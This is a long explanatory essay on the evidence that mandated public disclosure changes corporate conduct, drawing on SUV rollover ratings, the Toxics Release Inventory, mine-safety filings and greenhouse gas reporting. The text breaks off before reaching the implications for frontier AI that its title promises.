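# Does mandated disclosure change how companies behave? Evidence from other industries and what it implies for frontier AI

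## What is mandated disclosure, and how is it supposed to change companies?

Mandated disclosure legally requires a company to publish specified facts about itself or its products. The United States required ingredient lists on food shipped between states in 1906, regular accounts from publicly traded companies in 1933 and 1934, and factory-by-factory reports of toxic releases in 1986. Lawmakers have recently begun to require something similar from the companies that train the most capable AI models. Sponsors of these laws hope that companies will address unflattering facts if they have to publish them, even when the law doesn't forbid anything.

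American car safety offers an example. In 2000 a Houston television station reported on lawsuits over Firestone tires that blew out on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. The crashes killed 271 people in all. A Senate investigation found that sport utility vehicles (SUVs) in general rolled over more often than other cars, and that some models did so far more than others. Rollovers made up less than 4 percent of accidents but nearly a third of auto deaths. That November Congress passed a law to give buyers a rollover rating for each model, rather than requiring a safer design. Five stars meant at most a 10 percent chance of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash, and one star meant a chance of 40 percent or more. The idea was that buyers would avoid the one-star models and car makers would redesign them.

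In *Full Disclosure* (2007), a comparison of eighteen disclosure policies, Fung, Graham and Weil counted thirty SUV models with one or two stars in 2001 and only one in 2005. Over the same years, the number with four stars rose from one to twenty-four. They cautiously concluded that the law appeared to have worked. That may be right, but the car makers had also just been through a national scandal and a round of lawsuits, so they might have redesigned their vehicles without the star ratings, and the same kind of doubt applies to nearly every disclosure rule.

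### What the term covers

The rollover stars are an example of what Fung and colleagues call targeted transparency, a narrower class of mandated disclosure that uses a standard format and is meant to reduce a specific risk or improve a specific service. The standard format lets readers compare one car, factory or hospital with another. A law that requires a company to describe its risks but lets it choose the wording and scale is mandated disclosure but not targeted transparency. The discloser is the company that must publish, and the user is whoever lawmakers expect to act on what it publishes, though most statutes identify users only as "the public".

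Freedom-of-information law differs from mandated disclosure in that it opens the government's own documents and treats openness as an end in itself. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) make this distinction in *Targeting Transparency*. A targeted policy aims to reduce a particular harm, so one can check afterwards whether that harm shrank.

Confidential reporting to a regulator also differs from mandated disclosure, because the public doesn't see the information, even when the information is the same. The earliest factory-safety laws made employers record injury rates, but only the government could read them. In most American communities, a restaurant inspector's findings go into a government file. In Los Angeles County, restaurants have also displayed the findings in their windows as a letter grade since 1998.

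A standard specifies what a company must do, so under a rule on machine guards, a manager knows whether the factory complies. Under a disclosure rule, the company learns whether its conduct is acceptable only from how other people react, and everyone involved is free to do nothing. For some hazards, that freedom is a good reason to choose another tool. Weil and colleagues give the example of mercury in food, which some people would still eat if it were labeled rather than banned.

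### From published fact to changed conduct

Fung and colleagues call the process that leads from publication to improvement the action cycle, and it can fail at any step. First, a fact becomes public. Users then have to come across it, understand it and care enough to choose differently. The company has to notice that their choices have changed, work out why, and respond by reducing the risk rather than by doing something cheaper.

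People may not understand what is disclosed. Since 1983 American employers have had to give workers data sheets on the hazardous chemicals they handle. In one study cited in *Full Disclosure*, workers could understand only about 60 percent of the contents. Even a worker who understood everything would have to change jobs, or persuade the manager to use a different chemical, before anything improved.

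Users may also act on the information in ways that don't help. Suppose a nutrition label leads shoppers to buy cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, or to eat twice as many cookies because they are healthier. The label has changed behavior without reducing heart disease. Fung and colleagues therefore say that a policy has *effects* when people change what they do because of it, but is *effective* only when the discloser's response advances the purpose of the law.

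The signal can also fail on the company's side. A cereal maker whose sugary brand is losing sales may blame a rival's advertising. A car maker that reads the signal correctly may still need three or four years to bring out a new design. The discloser may also find it easier to improve the reported number than what it measures. Gaming means improving the reported measure while what it stands for stays the same or gets worse, as when surgeons turn away the sickest patients and their published death rates fall. A paper reduction is a fall in a reported figure that comes from a change in counting or estimating, not in conduct.

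Some managers act before users respond. Weil and colleagues point to chemical companies that took steps to cut toxic releases before the public or the press had reacted, and to water agencies that also moved early. This shortens the cycle and makes it harder to observe, because a researcher who looks for angry customers and finds none could wrongly conclude that the rule did nothing.

### Five channels into the company

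Public disclosure can change a company's behavior through pressure from customers, investors, regulators, courts or the public, or by showing its managers how its figures compare with those of its peers.

Disclosure can most obviously change companies through their customers, which is how the rollover stars were supposed to work. This works best when people see the information as they are choosing, and they need to have an alternative. A hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant. Investors have more at stake in the figures and employ people to read them. When investors sell, the share price falls, which makes raising capital more expensive and directly reduces the pay of top managers whose pay depends on the share price.

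Regulators can use published figures in ways that customers cannot. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) describes the American law that requires banks to publish their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and neighborhood. Regulators may consider those figures when a bank asks permission to merge. Bank executives hardly notice the figures in an ordinary year, but the figures matter a great deal during a merger. Courts can become involved when a plaintiff uses a published figure as evidence or when a company publishes a false one. A false figure in company accounts can bring criminal penalties.

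Public pressure matters most when the people a company harms are not its customers. A family that reads about the chemical plant next door and moves away does the plant no harm, but a protest at the gate or a week of bad press does. Few families read emissions data, though, so public pressure usually depends on an information intermediary, a third party such as a newspaper, analyst, campaign group or rating body that turns raw disclosures into something people can act on.

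The last channel works inside the company and doesn't depend on outsiders. The toxic-release law forced many companies to measure and add up their releases for the first time, and some chief executives who had to sign the reports said they had never before focused on the total. A standard format also lets them compare their results with competitors'. Finally, the reported figures help an environmental manager who has been asking for money for years make the case for it.

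Some of these channels are much stronger than others. Fung and colleagues examined eight American policies and judged that users' reactions had become a firm part of disclosers' decisions in only two of them, company accounts and restaurant grades. In both, investors or customers move their money soon after publication, and the company can see them do it. This may be what separates the rules that worked from those that failed, but the case evidence is needed to test that.

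### Why companies do not volunteer the facts

A law may be unnecessary, because good companies have every reason to advertise their quality. Once they do, buyers can infer that the companies that stay silent are bad. Economists call this result unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in articles published in 1981.

Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller knows its own quality and can prove it for free but cannot lie about it. Buyers pay sellers that disclose a price equal to their quality, and pay silent sellers a price equal to the average quality of the silent group. If everyone is silent, that average is 50, so every seller above 50 does better by disclosing. Now only sellers between 0 and 50 are silent, and the price they receive drops to 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 then disclose, the price drops to 12.5, and the process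 continues until the price falls to zero and sellers have disclosed without a mandate.

Now let disclosure cost 10, for testing and paperwork, say. A seller of quality *q* who discloses keeps *q* − 10. If everyone below some threshold *t* stays silent, buyers pay the silent *t*/2. The seller exactly at the threshold is indifferent, which gives

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

Every seller below 20 stays silent and receives 10. The threshold is always twice the cost of disclosure, so at a cost of 50 nobody discloses.

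Buyers in this example pay 10 for silent sellers' goods, which are worth 10 on average, so the silence does not hurt them on average. But it weakens sellers' incentive to improve. A silent seller who raises its quality from 5 to 15 still gets 10. If a law forced everyone to disclose, the same improvement would raise its price by 10. Unless sellers respond by improving, the mandate only makes the bottom fifth of them pay to disclose. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic literature, discusses why unraveling fails and then whether a mandate is desirable when it does. Whether a mandate is desirable depends heavily on whether companies change what they do.

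Unraveling also needs suspicious buyers. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model is cheaper over its lifetime. A suspicious customer would wonder which charts he chose not to show, but many people do not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then had to act. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the second player to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many of the second players were not skeptical enough when the first player disclosed nothing.

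If buyers in the example are this trusting and keep paying 50 when sellers stay silent, every seller whose goods are worth less than 50 will stay silent even when disclosure is free, and buyers will pay 50 for goods worth 25 on average. A column on VoxEU, a policy site for economists, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. However, the players in the experiment were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback. Buyers may therefore learn to distrust silence about something they buy every week, but not when they choose a heart surgeon once.

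The example leaves out two further obstacles. Weil and colleagues note that buyers may not know how much quality varies, so they have no baseline for interpreting a figure or its absence. And when the harm falls on outsiders, such as people living downwind of a factory, they buy nothing from the company and so cannot respond to its silence by paying less.

### How researchers tell whether a rule worked

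The rollover count compares 2001 with 2005, but measuring the effect of the star ratings requires comparing 2005 with what it would have been without them. Researchers call that unobservable alternative the counterfactual, and most of the skill in this research lies in finding a believable substitute for it. The rollover figures have no such substitute. In 2004 the regulator also changed the test, adding driving maneuvers to what had been a calculation from each vehicle's dimensions, so the stars did not measure quite the same thing in 2005 as in 2001.

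A difference-in-differences study estimates what would have happened without a rule by tracking a similar group that the rule does not cover. For example, if injuries fall from 10 a year to 6 at factories that must publish them, and from 10 to 8 at factories that need not, the estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of 2 a year, not 4. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and most arguments about such studies concern that assumption. Leakage, the shift of harm from units that must report to units that need not, inflates the estimate by making the uncovered group look worse. Early action lowers the estimate, because a company that cleaned up before the rule took effect has already lowered its starting point.

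An event study measures how share prices move around the date when news arrives. If a company's shares fall 3 percent on the day its figures come out, and shares in similar companies fall 1 percent, the researcher attributes the remaining 2 points to the news. This is a good test of whether investors learned something they thought would affect profits, but it doesn't directly measure whether the company then behaved any better.

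Regression to the mean can also make disclosure look more effective than it is. Extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, even when nothing has caused the change. If a hundred equally safe factories average four injuries a year, about ten of them will have seven or more in a given year by luck alone. If those ten are named in a published list, they will average about four the next year even if the list has no effect, and it will seem to have worked. This mistake is easy to make with rankings of the worst performers, especially when they include small workplaces, whose injury counts vary widely from year to year.

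The hardest problem is that the reported figure is often the only outcome anyone observes. Researchers have more reliable evidence about restaurants and car makers because others record hospital admissions for food poisoning and deaths in rollover crashes. Factories, by contrast, report their own toxic releases. According to Fung and colleagues, the law let companies choose among several estimating techniques, no one systematically audited the results, and changing techniques sometimes produced a sudden drop in reported pollution that did not necessarily reflect a real reduction.

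## Did the Toxics Release Inventory cut pollution?

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of the toxic chemicals that American plants release into the air, water and ground. Congress created it in 1986, two years after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people nearby. In The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*, Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell trace the law to safety fears after the disaster and to an existing right-to-know movement. The law set no limits on releases and left it to neighbors, customers and campaigners to object to them.

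Total reported releases then fell by 46 percent from 1988 to 1995. *Environmental Regulation vs. Environmental Information* (Harrison and Antweiler, 2001), a study of the similar register Canada set up in 1993, cites that figure and some of the praise that followed. Carol Browner, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for most of the 1990s, called the inventory one of the country's most effective means of protecting public health. Other admirers argued that it had outperformed every other EPA rule of the decade at a fraction of the cost. This praise assumes that the fall was real and that disclosure caused it, and there are good reasons to doubt both.

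### What plants report, and how they arrive at the numbers

At first, only manufacturing plants had to report, and only if they had at least ten full-time employees and made or used more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical. Power stations and metal mines now report too. Each facility files a separate report each year for every listed chemical above its threshold, and EPA publishes the results. The original list had about 300 chemicals. By 2022 it had 827, of which facilities reported on 522, according to E&E News' *EPA touts 21% drop in toxics emissions since 2013*.

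Plants can estimate the releases they report to the Toxics Release Inventory instead of measuring them. An engineer might take the weight of solvent the plant bought, subtract what left in the product, and report the difference as released. According to Harrison and Antweiler, EPA inspected about 3 percent of reports each year. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) found many errors in the files, including plants whose reported total was smaller than the sum of its parts. Most researchers start with the 1988 figures because they distrust those for 1987, the inventory's first year.

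For 2023, the latest year for which EPA's *Current Status and Planned Updates of TRI Tools* shows a national analysis, EPA counted 3.3 billion pounds of releases from 21,669 facilities, 21 percent less than ten years earlier. The total has risen recently, from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023, according to Borst (2025) in E&E News. These totals are not directly comparable with the 1988 total, because the lists of chemicals and industries have both grown. About two-thirds of the 2023 total is waste disposed of on land, mostly by metal mines, which did not report in 1988. Since 2014, electric utilities have made the largest cut in air releases, mainly in hydrochloric and sulfuric acid. Those acids come from burning coal, and utilities have had many reasons to burn less of it. The debate over whether disclosure cut pollution is therefore mostly about the program's first decade.

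### The case that disclosure worked

James Hamilton's 1995 event study is the best-known evidence that the figures gave people new information. As Harrison and Antweiler summarize it, companies that reported large releases were more likely to appear in the news, and this coverage led to stock market losses. The loss was smaller for companies with several sites in Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste sites. Investors already knew that those companies polluted, so the smaller loss suggests that share prices were responding to the new information.

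In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies that fared worst when the figures were published cut their emissions more than their peers did over the following three years. People usually describe these as the companies whose share prices fell most, but Harrison and Antweiler describe them as the companies with the most negative press. In either case, the result seems to connect publication to how companies behaved, which share-price falls alone cannot do.

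Khanna and colleagues found that investors in the chemical industry kept reacting year after year, punishing companies whose figures got worse and rewarding those that improved. Hamilton returned to the data in 1999 and found that plants cut releases more where voter turnout was higher. Turnout is a reasonable stand-in for a community's readiness to put pressure on a plant, and it predicted reductions when property values and education did not.

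Konar and Cohen's result could, however, reflect regression to the mean, because estimation errors can have the same effect here as luck has on injury counts. Suppose a plant that releases 100 tons every year mistakenly reports 130, and newspapers name it. The next year, its estimate will probably be closer to 100. If it reports exactly 100, it will appear to have cut its releases by 23 percent even though they haven't changed.

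Comparing the named companies with their peers doesn't fix this problem, because the peers' first figures were not alarming. A researcher could fix most of it by choosing the companies on one year's figures and measuring the change from the next year's. The size of the problem depends on how much of a bad first figure was temporary. A company that was dirty in 1988 because it ran an old, dirty plant would still have been dirty in 1989. But errors in the data make the problem worse, and the early data were unusually error-prone.

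The same problem affects a finding that Harrison and Antweiler call encouraging. In Canada, the best predictor of how much a plant cut its releases was its releases per employee in the previous period. They take this as a sign that the public or regulators were putting pressure on the dirtiest plants. But a plant that had overestimated its releases in the previous period would show the same pattern.

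The share-price evidence has a flaw of its own, which Bui pointed out. Event studies usually pool news that reached different companies on different days, so that chance movements in their shares cancel out. Here EPA published everyone's figures on the same day. Suppose 100 companies fall by an average of 0.4 percent, and that any one company's shares typically wander by 2 percent a day for unrelated reasons. If they wander independently, the average of all 100 wanders by only

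2 ÷ √100 = 0.2 percent,

and a fall of 0.4 percent is hard to put down to luck. Now suppose that the shares move together slightly, with a correlation of just 0.05 between any two companies. The average then wanders by

2 × √(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49 percent,

and the same fall is unremarkable. When Bui allowed for the shared date in a study of oil companies, she found almost no significant reaction, and companies that reported releases looked much like those that reported none. Oil companies move together more than most, so her correction doesn't dispose of Hamilton's result, which came from many industries. It does make that result a good deal less certain than its fame suggests.

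### Reductions on paper

Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller published a survey of plants in 1998. According to Harrison and Antweiler, it found that more than half of the reported reductions in production-related waste were paper reductions. A plant might, for example, move a waste stream into a category that it no longer had to report. The survey shows that paper reductions were common, but not how much of the 46 percent they explain, because production-related waste is a broader measure than releases. It includes waste that a plant recycles or treats, which gives plants more opportunities to relabel waste.

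An earlier study for EPA looked at why reported figures had fallen between 1989 and 1990. The three most common reasons were lower production, a change in estimating method, and real reductions at the source. Lower production does reduce pollution, but only until production recovers. Harrison and Antweiler could see why a plant would understate its releases from the start, but not why it would fake a steady decline. They suggested that the changes in method might instead reflect some plants replacing old engineering estimates that had been too high with better measurements.

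*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations measured by EPA's pollution monitors. It is one of the few tests that does not rely solely on the plants' own reports. The large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations. Some mismatch would occur even if every report were accurate, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic, small businesses and areas upwind.

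They added a second test, based on first digits. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, the first digit is a 1 far more often than a 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of each first digit *d* as

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*),

which is about 30 percent for 1 and under 5 percent for 9. The intuition is that a quantity has to double to get from 100 to 200 but needs to grow by only a ninth to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends less time among the nines. People who make numbers up tend not to reproduce this pattern. For lead and nitric acid, the plants' reports did not follow it, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

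*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) tested figures from 7,684 sites and found that they closely matched the expected pattern, with no sign of widespread error or manipulation. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the 2024 test used each site's total releases across all chemicals. Bad figures for lead could easily go unnoticed in a total made up mostly of chemicals released in larger amounts. The article's explanation of one of its two significance tests is also muddled, so its conclusion depends mainly on the other, which measures the average gap between expected and observed shares.

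Checking first digits against Benford's law can catch invented numbers, but it can't catch the main worry, which is a general understatement or a switch to a method that gives lower figures. If every plant reported half of what it released, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant does not change the pattern.

Reported figures may also depend on who can check them. Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, looked at states that fined plants for failing to report. The fines mostly made no difference to reported releases, lowering them only for substances that regulators could easily monitor.

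### Other things that were cleaning up factories

Part of the fall was real, but plants might have cleaned up anyway, because other rules were tightening at the same time. The United States amended its Clean Air Act in 1990, and air rules apply to chemicals that make up 39 percent of releases by weight in Bui's sample of long-term reporters. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including some on the inventory's list. In 1991 EPA invited thousands of companies to join 33/50, a voluntary program to halve their releases of 17 common chemicals by 1995. Those releases had fallen by more than half by 1994, but all 17 chemicals also came under the Clean Air Act.

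Bui (2005) tried to separate these causes in petroleum refining. The industry has few plants and a well-understood process, and crude oil makes up over 90 percent of a refinery's input, so a refinery can't easily swap a listed chemical for an unlisted one. Reported toxic air releases fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1995 while production rose. Between 1987 and 1992, refineries used more benzene, toluene, xylene and sulfuric acid but reported smaller releases of them, which means they were wasting less if the reports were accurate.

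The toxic reductions most likely came from equipment and spending meant to control other pollutants. Toxic air releases rose and fell with emissions of ordinary pollutants such as sulfur and nitrogen oxides, which the government limits directly. They were lower where refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants, and they responded to the stricter rules that apply in counties that fail to meet the national air quality standard. Bui concluded that the toxic reductions were largely a by-product of conventional regulation.

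Bui still thought disclosure played a role, most probably by giving state and local governments data to regulate with. Refineries in states with numerical goals for cutting toxics released less per barrel of capacity. This part of her evidence is weaker because she classified states by their 1999 policies, while her refinery data mostly come from earlier years. Some states may therefore have set their goals after releases had fallen.

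In a 2011 paper, Bui followed 7,157 manufacturing plants from 1988 to 2003 to estimate the effects of pollution-prevention programs, which offer plants help such as free technical advice, training and grants. State programs were associated with a fall of 11.5 to 12.4 percent in the average plant's releases. States adopted them in different years, which allowed her to compare plants with and without a program. Her estimate for the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 is much larger, at 65 to 76 percent, but it is much less credible as a measure of that law alone. Her basic model treats the act as applying to every plant from 1990 onward, so the estimate could include the effects of anything else that changed across the country after 1990, including the slow effects of disclosure. The act was also partly a disclosure rule, since it required plants to add information on recycling and waste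 prevention to their inventory reports.

Disclosure can get credit for reductions that regulation caused, and the most striking example is Canada. On-site releases reported to its National Pollutant Release Inventory fell by 30 percent between 1993 and 1998. Harrison and Antweiler went through the reports plant by plant and found that, among plants reporting in both years, ten accounted for 73 percent of the reduction. Kronos Canada, a paint pigment maker in Quebec, alone accounted for about half. It had changed its process after the federal and provincial governments took enforcement action against it. Many of the other large reductions came from pulp and paper mills, the only industry that faced new national discharge rules in those years. Excluding Kronos and the mills, releases rose by 7 percent.

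That subtraction does not prove that disclosure did nothing in Canada. Releases from the remaining plants might have risen by more than 7 percent if nobody had published them, and some of the mills might have made cuts without the new rules. Canadian regulators were also less inclined to sue than American ones, so a company had less to fear from publishing embarrassing figures. But anyone looking only at the national total would have credited the register with cuts that inspectors and prosecutors brought about. Harrison and Antweiler also tested whether the threat of regulation was enough by itself. Plants releasing chemicals that the government had declared toxic but not yet regulated did much less to cut them than plants under actual rules.

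### Cleaner in pounds, but not always in harm

The totals add up pounds of very different substances. If the public watches the total, a company gets the most credit per dollar by cutting the releases that are cheapest to cut, which may not be the most dangerous. When Harrison and Antweiler weighted Canada's releases by long-term toxicity to humans, the 30 percent fall became a 9 percent rise. Waste that plants sent elsewhere for disposal fell by 1 percent by weight but rose by 234 percent when weighted by toxicity. Toxicity scores are crude and don't measure whether anyone came into contact with the chemicals, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but the direction is still worrying.

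Some of the pollution also shifted from one place to another. Nearly all of the Canadian reduction came from an 85 percent fall in releases to surface water, while releases to air rose by 13 percent and underground injection rose by 77 percent. In the American chemical industry, Khanna and colleagues found that companies punished by investors cut their on-site releases but shipped more waste off site, and the total did not fall. Waste may well be safer in a landfill than in a river, but the plant's neighbors are less likely to see it there.

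Bui (2012), in *What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior*, found a less alarming pattern in American refineries, where raw and toxicity-weighted releases both fell substantially from 1988 to 2003, though by different amounts and along different paths. She also showed how hard it is to separate out the effects of other rules. When new gasoline standards made refiners use less butane, which the inventory does not list, they compensated with processes that emit other pollutants, including ammonia and sulfuric acid. A fuel rule could therefore change a refinery's toxic releases.

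Nobody can observe a switch to unlisted chemicals. When Bui wrote, EPA's general chemical register held more than 75,000 substances, and the inventory covered fewer than 1 percent of them. Her finding that refineries did not clean up by switching is reassuring about refineries, but she chose them because they have so little room to switch, and makers of paints or adhesives have much more. Lawmakers have since tried to keep the inventory current for at least one group of chemicals, the long-lasting PFAS family, through a 2020 law that requires EPA to add new members every year. National Law Review's *EPA Adds PFHxS-Na to Toxics Release Inventory* (2026) describes the latest addition, which plants must report above 100 pounds a year.

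### Why nobody has run a clean test

Before 1987 nobody in the United States tracked toxic releases nationally. The law meant to reduce releases also produced the first national data on them, so there is no earlier trend from which to project what would have happened without it. Plants outside the inventory can't serve as a comparison group because they have no published release data. If releases were already falling by 5 percent a year before Bhopal and continued to fall at that rate, the inventory would have recorded a substantial decline without causing any of it.

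Bui found limited evidence from before the law. Census records show that refineries' average use of the most important listed materials fell between 1982 and 1987 and then grew. This does not settle whether releases were falling, since a refinery can use less of a chemical and spill more of it, but it shows that refineries' use of these materials was already changing before reporting began.

Studying chemicals added to the list later runs into the same difficulty, because plants' public figures for a new chemical begin only when they have to report it. Toffel and Dowell, with Anil Doshi, used an expansion of the list to study which plants did better after disclosure. In The Regulatory Review, they report better trends at plants close to their headquarters or to sister plants, and at privately held ones. Large plants did worse than small ones where there were few other employers, which fits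 the idea that a dominant local employer can ignore its neighbors. All the plants compared had to disclose, so these comparisons can't measure how much disclosure achieved overall.

The best recent evidence comes from changes in state freedom-of-information laws, which also cover environmental agencies' files. *Freedom of Information and Corporate Pollution* (Cordis, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) scored each state's law on ten features, such as limits on fees and deadlines for replying, and followed 617 public companies from 1991 to 2020. When a state strengthened its law by one point, companies' reported toxic emissions there fell relative to emissions in states where the law did not change. The working paper gives the effect as about 5 percent in its introduction and as a 3.5 percent fall in emissions per employee in its results.

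Unlike the inventory studies, this one has data from before and after the change for both the affected plants and the comparison group. Cordis and colleagues found no difference in trends before the laws changed, and the estimated effect was similar in 396 pairs of plants in the same industry, within 100 kilometers of each other but in different states. The effect was concentrated in states with more corruption and more lenient environmental policies, which suggests that access to records worked partly by making officials do their jobs. The study still relies on plants' own reports. It also measures the effect of giving outsiders access to government files when every plant in the study was already reporting to the inventory. The results make it more plausible that information can cut pollution, but they can't show what effect the inventory itself had after 1988.

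### How much of the fall to credit to disclosure

No study isolates disclosure's share of the 46 percent, but a very rough estimate is possible. If half of the reported fall existed only on paper, as Natan and Miller found for production-related waste, 23 percentage points were real. If conventional regulation caused at least half of the real fall, as Harrison and Antweiler concluded for Canada, disclosure caused at most about 12 points, or a quarter of the reported fall. Both steps apply a share found in one setting to another, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. It also leaves out disclosure's effect on regulation. Where a state tightened its rules because of what the inventory revealed, some of the reduction credited to regulation is also due to disclosure.

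We can be fairly confident that disclosure by itself caused less than half of the reported decline. It probably caused some of it, given the reactions of the press and investors, the effect of voter turnout and the later results on open records. But each of these is indirect or disputed, so we can be only moderately confident. A reasonable guess is that the direct effect was at most a quarter of the decline, though our confidence in that number should be low.

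## What changed when mine injuries, greenhouse gases and drinking-water violations had to be published?

The disclosure rules for mine safety, greenhouse gases and drinking water have produced more credible estimates than any available for the Toxics Release Inventory. This is because each rule exempted some companies or utilities, or imposed weaker requirements on them, and most of the studies can draw on records from before publication began. The estimated effects on companies are fairly modest, mostly between 7 and 13 percent.

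### Mine safety records that were already public

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, responded by adding a mine safety section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law that Congress passed that year. Section 1503 requires companies that own American mines and file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, to include their mines' serious violations, proposed fines, deaths and legal actions in their annual and quarterly reports. If an inspector orders miners out of an area because of imminent danger, an American company must also announce the order in a separate filing within four business days.

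The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects mines, has kept a public database of inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000. It usually posts inspection results within a day, so investors could see them before any company filed a report. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used this duplication to measure the effect of repeating public information in financial reports.

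Repeating the violations in annual reports could matter because the database lists mines one at a time, often under a subsidiary's name. Berkshire Hathaway, for example, owned an energy company that owned a utility that owned two-thirds of the company running the Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming. Few Berkshire shareholders would have made that connection. Berkshire's annual report now has a table of its mines and their violations. Senior managers also have to certify the reports, which makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know about the violations.

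Christensen and colleagues compared mines owned by 151 SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners do not file with the SEC, using data from 2002 to 2013. Their analysis of citations, which inspectors issue for violations, included 2,726 covered mines and 23,533 others. After the rule took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent at the covered mines relative to the rest. Injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner, or kept one off work for at least a week, fell by about 13 percent, or roughly one fewer a year for every 500 full-time workers.

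The injury result matters more than the citation result, because inspectors may go easier on a company when they know that investors will see the citation. Serious injuries are also hard to hide, and misreporting them can lead to prison. If inspectors had been downgrading serious violations to minor ones, which companies don't have to report to investors, minor citations should have gone up, but they also fell.

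The improvement had a cost. Coal mined per hour of work fell by 7.1 percent at covered mines relative to the others. Christensen and colleagues assumed that wages were about 12.5 percent of a mine's revenue, which gives an added labor cost of

0.071 × 0.125 ≈ 0.9 percent of revenue.

The paper's abstract and a summary in Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change* both put the fall in productivity at 0.9 percent, about one-eighth of the actual fall. The published version of the study, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), also reports fewer citations and injuries and lower productivity.

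### Was it the disclosure or the disaster?

The explosion that led to the rule could have made mines safer by itself. That would bias the comparison only if the explosion affected SEC-registered owners more than others. It might well have, since large public companies are easier targets for public anger.

Christensen and colleagues tested this using two accidents in West Virginia in January 2006, one of them at the Sago mine. The accidents killed 14 workers and led Congress to pass a safety law that applied to every mine, whoever owned it. Press coverage and internet searches about mine safety jumped much as they did in 2010. Yet the mines that Dodd-Frank would later cover responded in the same way as other mines, and the two groups' injury and citation rates showed no significant difference in trend before Dodd-Frank. This is good evidence that public outrage alone did not produce the gap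 that opened after 2010.

It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because inspectors may have acted differently after the second disaster. If they concentrated on mines owned by large public companies, those mines would have become safer with or without the new filings. Extra inspection hours could also have lowered the number of citations per inspection hour, because inspectors find the obvious violations in the first few hours. Christensen and colleagues got similar results using citations per hour worked, which extra inspections would tend to increase. Matching mines by size and type also made little difference, but matched mines could still have received very different attention from inspectors after 2010. Targeted enforcement is the most serious remaining doubt about the study, and it could account for part of the 13 percent.

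### Did investors do it?

Investors seem to have noticed the filings. When a company announced an imminent danger order, its shares fell by an average of 0.41 percent over two days, after adjusting for the market. A company worth $10 billion would lose $41 million, equal to more than a quarter of all the fines MSHA issued in 2011. The fall was 0.77 percent for coal mines and about 2 percent after a company's first announcement.

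The before-and-after comparison is more informative. When these orders appeared only on MSHA's website, share prices barely moved over the following five days. Once companies also had to announce them, the average five-day fall was 0.70 percent. The orders came on different dates, so these results largely avoid the shared-date problem that Bui identified in the studies of toxic releases. They are still imprecise, because the overall two-day fall and the before-and-after difference in averages are significant only at the 10 percent level. Chance alone would produce results this large up to one time in ten.

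Mutual funds reacted too, cutting their holdings by 0.7 percent more in quarters when an order appeared on the website than in other quarters, and by a further 0.9 percent when the company also announced it. Funds that advertise themselves as socially responsible sold far more, but they owned only about 0.3 percent of the average company's shares, so their sales can't have worried many managers.

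It is less clear that investor pressure made the mines safer. Three-quarters of the covered companies announced no imminent danger orders between 2010 and 2014. Managers may have improved safety to avoid having to announce one, or because they were now signing the safety table every quarter. The study can't separate these explanations. The share-price results show only that investors can treat a public fact as news when it is repeated somewhere they look.

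### Greenhouse gases and the plant next door

Greenhouse gases are a harder test for disclosure, because one plant's emissions make no noticeable difference to its neighbors. Since 2010, the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required large industrial facilities, in most cases those that emit at least 25,000 tons a year, to measure their emissions. EPA first published the figures in January 2012, so researchers have two years of emissions data from before publication.

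*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared American facilities with Canadian ones, which had been publishing their emissions since 2004. It excluded power plants, which already reported in detail, as well as landfills, government-owned facilities and all facilities in California, where environmental rules are stricter. From 2010–2011 to 2012–2013, emissions from the American facilities fell by 7.9 percent relative to those from Canadian facilities in the same industries.

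Facilities do not seem to have cut emissions by moving production abroad. The cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement, whose products are too heavy to ship far. Emissions per unit of output also fell by about 7 percent, but that estimate is less certain because Tomar had to infer output from other pollutants. It is also no longer statistically significant when he adds all his controls.

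Tomar attributes the cuts mainly to managers comparing their plants with their competitors'. His best evidence comes from a delay in publication. In 2012, managers could see how much carbon competing plants had emitted in 2010, but not yet in 2011. Plants whose 2010 emissions were high for their industry and state made larger cuts in 2012. When the analysis included both years, only the 2010 figures predicted the cuts, which suggests that managers were responding to the figures they could see. If the cuts were regression to the mean, the 2011 figures should have predicted them better because they were more recent.

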